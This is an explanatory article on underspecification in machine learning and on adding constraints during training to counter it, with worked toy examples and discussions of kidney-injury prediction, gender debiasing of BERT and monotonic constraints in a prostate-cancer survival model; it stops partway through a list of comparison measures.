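# Adding constraints and objectives during training to fix underspecification in machine learning

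## What underspecification is and what adding specification means

Underspecification is a weakness in how developers build machine-learning models, in which one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well in testing but behave differently in use. Developers usually test a model by setting aside some of their examples at random, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring how well it predicts the ones they set aside. A high score is good evidence that the model will predict well on more data of the same kind, but poor evidence that it will do so at a hospital with different equipment or for patients whom the data barely cover. Two models with identical scores may differ a great deal in those cases.

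D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave the standard account of underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), which they first circulated in 2020. They reported the problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics.

The obvious remedy for underspecification is to add requirements to the procedure, through a constraint, a penalty, a changed objective or a rule for choosing among trained models. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, lists constraints on the type of model and additions to the training data among the proposed strategies. Any such requirement is an *added specification*. A model can satisfy an added specification perfectly and still be no better, as a very small example shows.

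### Pipelines, predictors and the near-optimal set

D'Amour and colleagues use *pipeline* to mean the full procedure for training and validating a model, including the data, the architecture, the settings of the training algorithm and the rule for picking the final version. A *predictor* is one trained model that the pipeline returns, a function f that turns an input x into a prediction f(x). In most pipelines, the random seed (a number that fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples) differs from run to run, so two runs of the same pipeline return different predictors.

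Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. What a developer wants is the predictor with the lowest average loss over the whole population of cases, where the loss ℓ is a number for how wrong one prediction is. Nobody has the whole population. ERM therefore minimises the average over the n training examples instead, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out:

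(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Held-out performance* is a model's score on data that the developer randomly set aside from the same source as the training data. Because the split is random, the held-out examples share every pattern in the training examples, including the accidental ones.

The *near-optimal set*, written F*, contains every predictor that a pipeline could return whose held-out performance is close to the best. A pipeline is underspecified when the members of F* behave differently somewhere that matters. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) uses the related term "Rashomon effect", and *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) uses "model indeterminacy" and "predictive multiplicity".

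D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe underspecification as the gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind when they build a model and the ones the pipeline enforces. Whether a model meets the remaining requirements depends on arbitrary choices, such as the seed, the order of the data or the hardware.

To see the gap, one needs an evaluation that probes something held-out performance does not measure. D'Amour and colleagues call such an evaluation a *stress test* and distinguish three designs:

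- A *stratified* test compares performance across subgroups of the data. For a model that recognises skin conditions in photographs, the team compared patients with different skin types.
- A *shifted* test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a known way. For a model that detects eye disease, the team used images from a type of camera that was absent from training.
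- A *contrastive* test changes one detail of an input and records whether the output moves. One might swap "he" for "she" in a sentence whose meaning for the task stays the same.

In their best-known demonstration, the team trained fifty ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same data, changing only the random seed. The classifiers performed practically the same on the ordinary validation images. On copies of those images with added blur, pixelation or altered contrast, D'Amour and Heller report that accuracy on some tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the clean images. The skin and eye models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the seed affecting stress-test scores more than standard scores, which barely changed.

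### An example with two weights

D'Amour and colleagues compare an underspecified pipeline to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, such as one equation with two unknowns. Such a system has many solutions and no way to choose among them.

Let the label y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. The model sees two signals. Say that x₁ is a sign of the disease itself, and x₂ is a mark that one hospital's scanner happens to leave on the images of its sick patients. In the training data both signals match the label exactly, so x₁ = x₂ = y. The model is linear:

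f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

On the training data this equals (w₁ + w₂)y, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The held-out data come from the same hospital, so these pairs also get a perfect held-out score, and F* is the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1.

The *target domain* is the setting in which the deployer will use the model. There x₁ still equals y, but a different scanner reverses the mark, so x₂ = −y. The signal x₂ is a *shortcut feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not dependably in the target domain. The model's prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)y, which equals (1 − 2w₂)y on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The squared error is (2w₂y)², which equals 4w₂² because y² = 1.

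The seed determines which point on the line training reaches. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at the value the seed gave it. A run that starts at (0.4, −0.2) ends at (0.8, 0.2) and has a target error of 0.16. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8) and has a target error of 2.56, even though the two runs have identical held-out scores.

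Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), the pair on the line closest to the origin. It reaches this smallest-norm solution although nobody specified a preference for it. In the target domain, the solution outputs 0 for every patient and has an error of 1, the same as a model with no inputs.

| Added requirement | Weights that remain | Held-out error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
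| None | every pair with w₁ + w₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 upwards, without limit |
| Smallest norm | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore the scanner mark (w₂ = 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ignore the disease sign (w₁ = 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Neither weight negative | all pairs from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | between 0 and 4 |

Requirements like the one in the last row are common in practice. Someone who knows that both signals should count in favour of disease can forbid negative weights. This knowledge is true of the training data, and the constraint helps by ruling out pairs such as (−9, 10), which fit the training data but have a target error of 400. However, it still allows both the best predictor and one that predicts the opposite of the correct answer for every target patient.

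### Two claims about the remedy

D'Amour and colleagues concluded that further criteria for selecting a predictor from F* resolve underspecification and need not lower held-out performance. They based these conclusions partly on an experiment in predicting kidney injury from hospital records.

The table supports both, but resolving underspecification does not guarantee a good predictor. It means narrowing the choice to one predictor, or to several that behave alike, so any criterion that does this resolves underspecification by definition, even if it is the wrong criterion. In the example, requiring w₂ = 0 resolves it, but so does requiring w₁ = 0, which gives the worst result in the table. Fixing the random seed at 17 would also resolve it.

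The open question is whether people can supply the right one. The training data can't help them, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row of the example, and no analysis of the data could detect it if somebody swapped the two column headings. Someone who knows how the hospital made the images has to identify which column is a symptom and which is a scanner artefact. D'Amour and Heller accept this. In their view, a fuller specification requires engagement with the context of use, an understanding of how the data came about, and often domain expertise. They also expect the work to need repeating as the requirements and the world change.

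An added requirement can be met without reducing held-out performance only if F* contains a predictor that meets it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older kind of failure, in which training and deployment are structurally mismatched. The distinction greatly affects what a constraint can be expected to do. The older failure, here called *structural conflict*, occurs when the predictor with the best held-out performance must rely on a signal that fails in the target domain.

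A small change turns the example into such a case. Suppose that the disease sign is a noisy measurement, x₁ = y + e, where e is random, independent of y, and has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The scanner mark still matches the label exactly in training. The expected training loss is now

(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25w₁²

and only one pair brings it to zero: w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Every seed leads there. Repeated runs agree perfectly, held-out performance is perfect, and the target error is 4. If the developer now imposes w₂ = 0, the best remaining weight is w₁ = 0.8, and the held-out error rises from 0 to 0.2. The target error falls from 4 to 0.2. The constraint is as right as it was before, but now it has to be paid for, and a developer who judged it by held-out performance would throw it out.

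The two conditions are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. With a noise variance of 0.01, the same constraint raises held-out error by about 0.01, and many people would still count that as "about the best" held-out performance. A measured drop in performance also doesn't prove a structural conflict, since a badly tuned penalty can keep training from reaching members of F* that satisfy the constraint.

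### Where specification can enter

Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, divide a machine learning pipeline into four components: the training data, the set of hypotheses the model can express, the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis. They note that prior knowledge can in theory go into each. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes adding knowledge to the hypothesis set as choosing the architecture and settings, and adding it to the learning algorithm as adding a term to the loss function. A developer can therefore act on the data, the architecture, the loss or the choice among finished models. The right constraint in the example can take any of these forms.

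*Data.* The developer adds a copy of each training example with the scanner mark reversed and the label unchanged. Both w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ − w₂ = 1 must now hold, so the only solution is (w₁, w₂) = (1, 0). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this technique, data augmentation, as a way to remove features, and say it helps if the practitioner is lucky enough to pick the alterations that cancel the unreliable signal.

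The developer can add specification through the architecture by deleting x₂ from the inputs. This is the surest method when a signal has its own input column. A scanner mark is part of the image itself, so the developer has to find it before deleting it.

The developer adds a penalty, λw₂², to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. In the underspecified example, any λ above zero gives exactly (1, 0), because both the ordinary loss and the penalty are zero there. Under structural conflict, the result depends on λ. With the noise variance and λ both at 0.25, training settles at about (0.44, 0.44), where the held-out error is 0.06 and the target error is still above 1. The developer then needs some basis for choosing λ, which brings its own difficulties.

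A developer can choose among finished models by training many predictors and keeping the one that does best on a stress test or has the smallest w₂. This requires no change to training, but the choice is limited to the models the runs produce. If every run starts at (0, 0), every run ends at (0.5, 0.5), and there is no choice to make. Real pipelines may have a milder form of this problem. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search on the METABRIC breast cancer dataset for well-performing neural networks as different as possible from ones already trained. The search found three whose lists of important genes had no overlap with those of ten ordinary runs with different seeds, so the ten runs had evidently sampled only a small part of F*.

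### Four checks

Judging whether an added specification "worked" involves several questions, and research papers often answer only one and leave the reader to assume the rest. Four checks distinguish these questions.

*Compliance* is whether the predictor satisfies the requirement on new inputs as well as on the training examples. A linear model with w₂ = 0 complies trivially, because the weight is zero for every input. A penalty on a neural network usually acts only at the training points, and nothing guarantees the same behaviour elsewhere. A predictor can also satisfy the requirement as written but not its purpose. If the data contain a third column x₃ that duplicates the scanner mark, the model can satisfy w₂ = 0 exactly while still using the same signal through w₃, which gives a target error of 4w₃².

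*Spread* is whether repeated runs agree more than they did before the requirement was added. It is measured as it was for the fifty image classifiers, by changing only the seed and comparing the variation on a stress test with the variation in held-out performance. Less spread means that the requirement has narrowed the range of solutions, but not necessarily to a correct one, since all the runs under w₁ = 0 agree on the worst answer in the table. Averaging the predictions of many runs can also reduce spread without giving a correct answer. If the starting weights scatter evenly around zero, the average is close to (0.5, 0.5), a stable predictor with an error of 1.

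*Transfer* is whether performance improves in the target domain. This is the check that matters most to a deployer, and the easiest to spoil. Nearly every method has settings to choose, such as λ or the number of training steps. If researchers choose them using labelled examples from the target domain, those labels become an added specification, usually a stronger one than the method under test. For example, requiring that neither weight be negative leaves the target error anywhere between 0 and 4. If researchers train a hundred models under this constraint and keep the one that scores best on target labels, its error will be close to 0, and they would credit the constraint for a result that came from the labels.

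Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much this can matter by testing invariant risk minimisation, a penalty meant to favour signals that hold across several training sources, on coloured digits. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training sources, the penalty gave 51.8% accuracy in the unseen domain and ERM gave 52.0%. When they chose settings on target labels, the penalty gave 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Target labels helped both methods, but the penalty beat ERM only with them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report such "oracle" results, limiting each algorithm to twenty evaluations on the target data, but do not accept them as valid benchmarking.

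Underspecification means that held-out performance barely separates the candidates, so a developer without target labels has little to go on when choosing settings. This difficulty helps explain the bad habit of using target labels to choose. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) includes one alternative, which is to reserve a further environment, neither training nor target, only for choosing settings. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, recommend using one trained model for several target domains at once. In one of their experiments, on photographs grouped by background, choosing on target labels raised accuracy by 1.26 points when each target domain could have its own settings and by 0.72 points when three had to share.

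Yu and colleagues also describe a leak of information about the target domain that rules about tuning can't prevent. Most image models start from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photos that may resemble the supposedly unseen domain. On one benchmark of household and office objects, they got 67.9% when they retrained only the last layer of such a model and 65.5% when they retrained the whole network. Training more of the network on the source domains made the result worse, so much of the success in the target domain must have come from ImageNet.

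If adding the requirement does not reduce held-out performance, that fits underspecification; a reduction that persists after careful tuning points to structural conflict. Held-out performance has to be measured on the same trained model as the transfer check. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) found that research on VQA-CP did otherwise. VQA-CP is a benchmark of questions about images, arranged so that answers common in training are rare in the test set. Researchers tuned most methods on that test set, and many methods ended up exploiting the reversal. A baseline that drew answers at random beat the best published results on some kinds of question. Researchers then measured ordinary performance on a fresh copy of the model, retrained on a more balanced dataset, where the damage did not show.

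The two-weight example has a predictor of this kind. The pair (0, −1) gives the disease no weight and the scanner mark a weight of −1. Its error in the target domain is 0, the same as the right answer's, and tuning freely on target labels could produce it. Its error on held-out data from the original hospital is 4.

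## Removing a suspect signal from kidney-injury and language models

In the two-weight example, the right requirement was to ignore the scanner mark, and a developer could impose it by deleting one column. D'Amour and colleagues tried the same remedy on real hospital records, where the suspect signal was the time of day. Language-model researchers have tried to remove the association between gender and occupation, which has no column of its own to delete. The language experiments are more informative because one team repeated the remedy with 25 different random seeds.

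### Time of day in veterans' health records

The kidney experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* used the records of 703,782 US veterans to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 recurrent neural networks, which read a patient's record in time order and update an internal memory at each step. The networks used three types of recurrent cell (the unit that updates the memory), with five random seeds for each type.

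On held-out patients, the 15 models scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a normalised precision-recall measure. Precision is the share of a model's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of injuries it catches. The measure summarises the trade-off between them across all alarm thresholds and adjusts for how rare the injury is. The scores are too close to give a developer much reason to prefer one model to another.

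The models could reach such scores in more than one way. A blood test result is what D'Amour and Heller call a physiological signal, because it reflects the state of the patient's body. The hour of the test and the choice of tests are operational signals, which reflect how the hospital runs as well as the patient's condition. Operational signals can predict injury well where the data came from, since a doctor who orders an unusual test at three in the morning has probably noticed something wrong. The same order may not indicate a problem in a hospital with different routines.

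To see how much the models relied on operational signals, the team altered the test records without changing the models. One intervention shifted the time of day, and a stronger one also removed laboratory tests. Within each time slot, the spread of scores across models was between 1.14 and 1.22 on the original records. It rose to between 1.40 and 1.64 after the time shift, and to between 1.64 and 1.96 when laboratory tests were also removed.

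This effect is moderate, and the seed may not account for all of the spread, because the 15 models also differ in cell type. Removing a laboratory test removes its result as well as the fact that someone ordered it, so this stronger intervention tests reliance on hospital routine less cleanly than the time shift does.

For the first complication, the team compared two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, one of the three cell types) that differed only in their seed. They recorded each model's decision, "at risk" or "not at risk", for each patient at each point in time, then altered the patient records and noted which decisions flipped. The number of flips in each direction depended on the seed, and the two models mostly flipped on different cases. Each flipped decision depended on the time of day or the pattern of tests, because nothing else had changed. The seed therefore influenced which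 patients would get an alarm for operational reasons, which the average score does not show.

### Training without the timestamp

To add a specification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained one LSTM without the timestamp, and they present the result as preliminary. The retrained model scored 0.368 on held-out patients, against 0.346 to 0.366 for the original 15. (The original scores are those given earlier, divided by 100.) Removing the timestamp evidently did not reduce performance, so F* contains a predictor that does not use it. A difference of 0.002 from a single run is not enough to show an improvement.

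However, D'Amour and colleagues report no stress test for the retrained model and no repeats with other random seeds. Of the four checks, they carried out only the one on whether held-out performance fell. The experiment supports their view that adding a requirement need not lower held-out performance, but it can't show that this requirement made the predictions more dependable.

The time-shift test would not have helped, because a model with no timestamp input passes it automatically, provided that the test alters only that input. It would be more useful to retrain with several seeds, remove laboratory tests as before, and see whether fewer decisions now flip and the models agree more on which ones. Checking transfer would still require data from a hospital with different routines, since the altered records come from the same veterans.

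The deletion also may not have achieved its purpose. After removing the timestamp, the team could still decode the time of day with 85% accuracy, because hospitals do different things at different hours. The retrained model may therefore still use the time of day.

The earlier example shows roughly how much a leftover proxy can matter. In the version with a noisy disease sign, x₁ = y + e, where e has variance 0.25. If we delete the scanner mark x₂ but keep a third input x₃ that matches the mark 85% of the time, with errors unrelated to e, the best weights on the training data are about 0.67 for x₁ and 0.23 for x₃. The table shows what happens when the scanner mark reverses in the target domain and x₃ still matches it 85% of the time.

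| Inputs the model may use | Held-out error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Disease sign, scanner mark and proxy | 0 | 4 |
| Disease sign and proxy | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Disease sign only | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Deleting the mark removes most of the harm, but the proxy still nearly doubles the target error. Held-out performance is also better with the proxy, so a developer who relied on that measure would delete the mark but mistakenly keep the proxy. These numbers come from an invented case, and nobody can tell from the held-out score of 0.368 whether the kidney data would be better or worse.

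### Gendered correlations in BERT

Developers can't remove gender from a language model by deleting a column of data. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in blanked-out words in a large body of text (pre-training), and developers then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller dataset (fine-tuning). The pre-training text contains more male doctors and female nurses than female doctors and male nurses, and the model can use this pattern even when a sentence gives no reason to. D'Amour and colleagues found that some BERT-based models rely on the pattern more than others, depending on the random seed used in training.

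Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, built four measures of this reliance:

- The pronoun test uses template sentences with a profession, another person and a pronoun, and asks whom the pronoun refers to. The measure is the correlation r between a model's readiness to link "she" to a profession and the share of women in that profession in US labour statistics. A model that ignores the stereotype should be close to zero.
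- The similarity test compares a sentence about a nurse, say, with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. It uses the same kind of correlation.
- The biography test has a model guess people's professions from biographies on the web. It measures how steeply the gap in accuracy between men and women rises with the gender balance of the profession.
- The completion test, DisCo, has a model fill a blank in sentences such as one about what a person studied at college. It counts the answers that differ significantly by gender, with either gendered nouns or first names in the sentence.

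Held-out accuracy predicted these measures poorly. Two sizes of ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, both resolved pronouns with an accuracy of 0.92, but their correlations with the labour statistics were 0.28 and 0.50.

Webster and colleagues tried two remedies. *Counterfactual data augmentation*, or CDA, copies each sentence that contains a listed gendered word and replaces the word with its partner, so "the man who pioneered the church" also appears as "the woman who pioneered the church". Both words then occur equally often in every such context, so linking one of them to a profession no longer improves the model's predictions. This is like copying each training example with the scanner mark reversed.

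*Dropout* switches off a random fraction of the network's internal values at each training step. Developers normally use it to reduce overfitting. Webster and colleagues increased the fraction because dropout interrupts the mechanism that reinforces associations between words in a sentence. Unlike CDA, dropout requires no list of words and makes no reference to gender.

For the large version of BERT, they report these averages over five restarts of fine-tuning, with standard deviations where they give them:

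| Measure | Original | More dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun correlation | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| Similarity correlation | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.21 |
| Biography slope | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Pronoun accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Similarity accuracy | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.89 ± 0.01 |
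| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

CDA reduced both correlations with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout did better on pronouns and names but lowered pronoun accuracy by five points. On ALBERT, CDA did better on pronouns, lowering the correlation from 0.50 to 0.12, while dropout lowered it to 0.21. With either method, ALBERT's accuracy fell by about a point and its DisCo scores rose slightly.

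The dropout column probably overstates how much dropout would reduce a correlation that nobody had measured. Webster and colleagues tried a grid of dropout settings and show the one with the lowest correlations, so they chose the setting using the same measures they report.

CDA brought the average similarity correlation close to zero, but the standard deviation across the five restarts rose from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer who fine-tunes once could easily get a model with a clear correlation in either direction. These figures are rough because there were only five restarts, but a lower average is plainly not evidence of less spread.

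The biography test is the closest of the four to ordinary use because it involves real text, and neither remedy improved results on it. Webster and colleagues caution against reading much into this because they found errors in the dataset's labels. Still, the clear successes are on artificial sentences, most of which draw on the same list of gendered words as CDA.

The results after fine-tuning are more encouraging. A developer who fine-tunes a treated model usually adds no requirement about gender, so the correlation might return. On the similarity task, it partly returned as fine-tuning went on, but it stayed lower in the treated models than in the original BERT.

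### The same remedy over 25 seeds

All five restarts in that study began from the same pre-trained model, so they can't show whether CDA works on BERT in general or only on the one copy that Webster and colleagues treated. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. A developer measures a correlation of 0.35 in one model and 0.25 after a treatment. A new model that gets the treatment from the start of pre-training has a correlation of 0.30. The developer can't tell whether starting the treatment early is worse or the new model just had an unlucky seed.

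They pre-trained BERT 25 times with different seeds, then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, a method they call incremental CDA. They also trained 25 new models from scratch on such text, for two million steps each. For every pre-trained model, they fitted five pronoun resolvers and measured the correlation with the labour statistics as before.

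The untreated models had correlations from 0.1 to 0.7, while their accuracy on the test sentences stayed at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. Incremental CDA lowered the range to between 0.0 and 0.4. Because the two ranges overlap, comparing one untreated model with one treated model from another seed could wrongly suggest that CDA increases the correlation, for example if their correlations were 0.1 and 0.4.

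Sellam and colleagues avoid this by pairing each treated model with the untreated model it came from. They estimate the uncertainty with a resampling procedure they call the Multi-Bootstrap. Each draw picks 25 seeds at random from the 25, allowing repeats, and does the same with the 60 occupations in the test. They compute the average difference between treated and untreated models for each of 1,000 draws. The p-value is the share of draws in which the treatment fails to help.

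The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). Accuracy went from 0.626 to 0.623, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that CDA reduces the correlation across seeds with almost no loss of accuracy, though it helped most seeds but not all. The range also narrowed from 0.6 to 0.4. But the worst treated model, at 0.4, had about as high a correlation as the average untreated one, so anyone deploying a treated model would still have to measure that model's correlation.

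Starting CDA from scratch gave a correlation of 0.192, against 0.256 for the incremental version in an unpaired comparison. The p-value was 0.132, so the extra benefit may be due to chance, and training from scratch took forty times as many steps on altered text. If the team had resampled only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations as fixed, the p-value would have been 0.005, compared with 0.053 if it had resampled only the occupations. Repeating a run over many seeds therefore isn't enough by itself, because a short list of test cases also adds random variation.

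The untreated models in this comparison had no extra training, so another 50,000 steps on ordinary text might also have lowered the correlation. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) address a similar doubt in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They pre-trained a small BERT-like model on about 100 million words, which took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. CDA enlarged their text by about 59%, so as a control they duplicated random sentences in the original text to enlarge it by the same amount.

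CDA clearly reduced bias, while the control reduced it only a little. Both slowed the learning of grammar to a similar degree, so the slowdown seems to come from repetition rather than from balancing the genders, and with longer training the CDA model came close to the baseline. Trhlik and colleagues report that trajectories varied only slightly across several seeds. Their bias score averages two tests of whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences, so it complements the pronoun result but doesn't replicate it.

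They also found that bias and language performance rose together, with a correlation of 0.753 across 16 standard language models and 0.833 across nine small ones. Some of what makes a model better at language may also carry stereotypes, so such remedies may sometimes reduce performance. However, these models differ in size, design and data, so the comparison can't establish a structural conflict between reducing bias and improving performance within any one pipeline, and the CDA results suggest that for gender the conflict is weak.

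Other recent work measures how bias varies with the seed without trying to reduce it. *PolyPythias* (2025) tracks gender bias over fifty pre-training runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measures cognitive biases (human-like errors of judgement) in models fine-tuned three times on the same instructions. Some bias scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, while scores on a general knowledge test varied somewhat less.

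*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports the opposite for a different measure. It measures how fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations of social groups, and the standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.003. Both results can hold, because a model's answers can vary across seeds even when its representations are stable. Anyone who claims that a debiased model is stable across seeds therefore has to specify the measure.

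### Gender without the gendered words

CDA depends on its word list including the words that signal gender, just as deleting the timestamp depends on no other feature recording the time. In BERT, CDA cut the DisCo score for gendered nouns such as "the woman" from 1.0 to 0.1, but the score for first names such as "Maria" only from 3.4 to 3.1, so names still carried the signal.

Webster and colleagues tested whether CDA affects words outside its list by swapping only names beginning with A to M and then measuring DisCo on all names. When the replacement name was of random gender, the score fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for A to M and from 2.5 to 2.0 for N to Z. The names that weren't swapped improved much less, so a developer can't assume that covering half of the relevant words will deal with the rest.

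Too much CDA can also overcorrect. In an early version, Webster and colleagues continued training on only the swapped sentences. This moved the correlations further, sometimes below zero, which meant the model had learned the reverse stereotype.

A third approach removes gender from the finished model's internal representations instead of changing the text. One method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to detect gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. By design, linear classifiers then fail to detect gender, but Trhlik and colleagues note that nonlinear ones often still detect it. The evidence is also mixed for adversarial removal, which trains a model to prevent a classifier from detecting a demographic attribute such as gender. Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that such attributes could still be recovered afterwards, but Barrett and colleagues replied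 in 2019 that this holds only when the model is used on the data it was trained on.

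## Monotonic constraints in a model of prostate cancer survival

Deleting an input makes sense when a model should ignore it. Doctors want a survival model to use the stage of a patient's cancer, but they expect that a later stage will never raise the predicted chance of survival. A *monotonic constraint* enforces this kind of requirement by allowing the prediction to move in only one direction as one input rises and the others stay fixed. The ban on negative weights in the two-weight example was a simple case.

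Jacqueline Vallon and colleagues at Stanford imposed nine such constraints on a model of prostate cancer survival in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*.

### Nine expectations from five clinicians

Vallon and colleagues used the records of 85,432 patients in the National Cancer Database, a US registry. All were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and then had surgery or radiotherapy. The model used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% of the patients were.

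The team chose XGBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 70, and assigns a number to each final group, or leaf. Boosting builds many trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds up a patient's numbers from all the trees and converts the total into a probability.

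To choose the constraints, the team asked five clinicians how a rise in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival, all else being equal. It kept the features most of them agreed on and discussed these with its main clinical collaborator. Nine features remained: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with the disease), and two Gleason patterns, which grade how abnormal the cancer cells look. A rise in any of the nine should never raise predicted survival.

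XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of the program's documentation, gives the condition for a decreasing constraint on an input x:

f(…, x, …) ≥ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

The other inputs are the same on both sides of the inequality. Because it uses ≥ rather than >, a model in which the feature has no effect also satisfies it.

To look for violations, the team drew *partial dependence* plots. For tumour stage, one sets every test patient's stage to the lowest value, leaves the rest of each record alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for each stage gives a curve. If zᵢ stands for the rest of patient i's record, the height of the curve at the value v is

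PD(v) = (1/N) Σ f(v, zᵢ)

The unconstrained model learned from 68,345 patients, yet its curves rose and fell irregularly for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern. This happened even at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data can't fully explain it.

Partial dependence is an average over patients, so it can hide violations of monotonicity. Suppose a later stage raises the prediction by 4 points for 40% of patients and lowers it by 6 points for the rest. The average falls by 2 points, so the curve looks correct even though the prediction moves in the wrong direction for 40% of patients. The plots also include predictions for some patients who could not exist. For example, setting everyone's tumour to the most advanced stage leaves many of them with an early overall stage.

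### How boosted trees obey a constraint

When a program grows a tree, it tries many ways to split the patients at each point and keeps the one that reduces the loss most. Under a decreasing constraint on age, it rejects any split on age that would give the older patients a higher number than the younger ones. Later splits on other features could still give some older patients higher numbers than younger ones, so the program also limits the numbers that each branch may contain.

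*A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) explains how LightGBM, a similar program, set these limits. In its example, the output has to increase from left to right, and the first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right. LightGBM took the midpoint, 0.45, as a ceiling for every later leaf on the left and a floor for every later leaf on the right, so no leaf on the left can exceed one on the right. A sum of increasing trees is also increasing, so the whole model satisfies the constraint. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025), XGBoost relies mainly on the same combination of restricted splits and bounded leaves.

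The constraint therefore holds for every possible patient, including patients at another hospital. It guarantees only the direction in which predictions change, so the predictions can still be inaccurate. In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), monotone models had no violations under any of four kinds of shift in the inputs, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate. This was unavoidable because the test changed the inputs and kept the outcomes the same.

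The midpoint rule also forbids some predictions that the constraint allows. In the LightGBM example, some points on the left have a true value of 0.7, and a tree could predict 0.7 for them without breaking the constraint, because the comparable points on the right are higher still. The rule caps their predictions at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues propose a slower method that identifies which leaves the constraint actually links, and it predicts 0.7. According to XGBoost's documentation, a constraint can also rule out every available split in the program's faster modes, which leaves trees needlessly shallow. Either effect can lower held-out performance without any structural conflict, as a badly tuned penalty can.

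### Equal scores and different predictions

Vallon and colleagues measured performance on held-out data mainly by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died. With the full training set, AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints, which agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' prediction that such requirements need not reduce performance. With the constraints, the three irregular curves only fell or stayed level.

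The team then repeated the comparison at 18 training sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. At each size it drew 300 random training sets and trained two models on each, one with the constraints and one without. The constrained models did better with 100 and 200 patients, but there was no visible difference from 300 upwards.

The gain at the smallest sample sizes makes sense because prior knowledge can replace some of the missing data, but it may not generalize. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit-risk datasets with three boosting programs, and the constraints lowered AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and largest on smaller ones where many features had constraints. The prostate model gained from its nine constraints with as few as 100 patients, so scarce data alone does not determine whether constraints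 help or hurt.

Vallon and colleagues also imposed the nine constraints backwards, so that a later stage or a higher age could never lower predicted survival. The models performed significantly worse at every training set size. They conclude that a developer needs reliable domain knowledge and cannot add arbitrary constraints without hurting performance.

This result also shows that the data determined the overall direction of the nine effects, since reversing those directions lowered performance. The data did not determine the bumps along the way, which the correct constraints removed. However, a bad constraint does not always lower performance, as the wrong requirement in the two-weight example showed.

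The team used three measures of how far the constrained and unconstrained models differed:

- the average gap between their predicted probabilities
- how often they disagreed about which of two patients, one a survivor and one not, had the better chance
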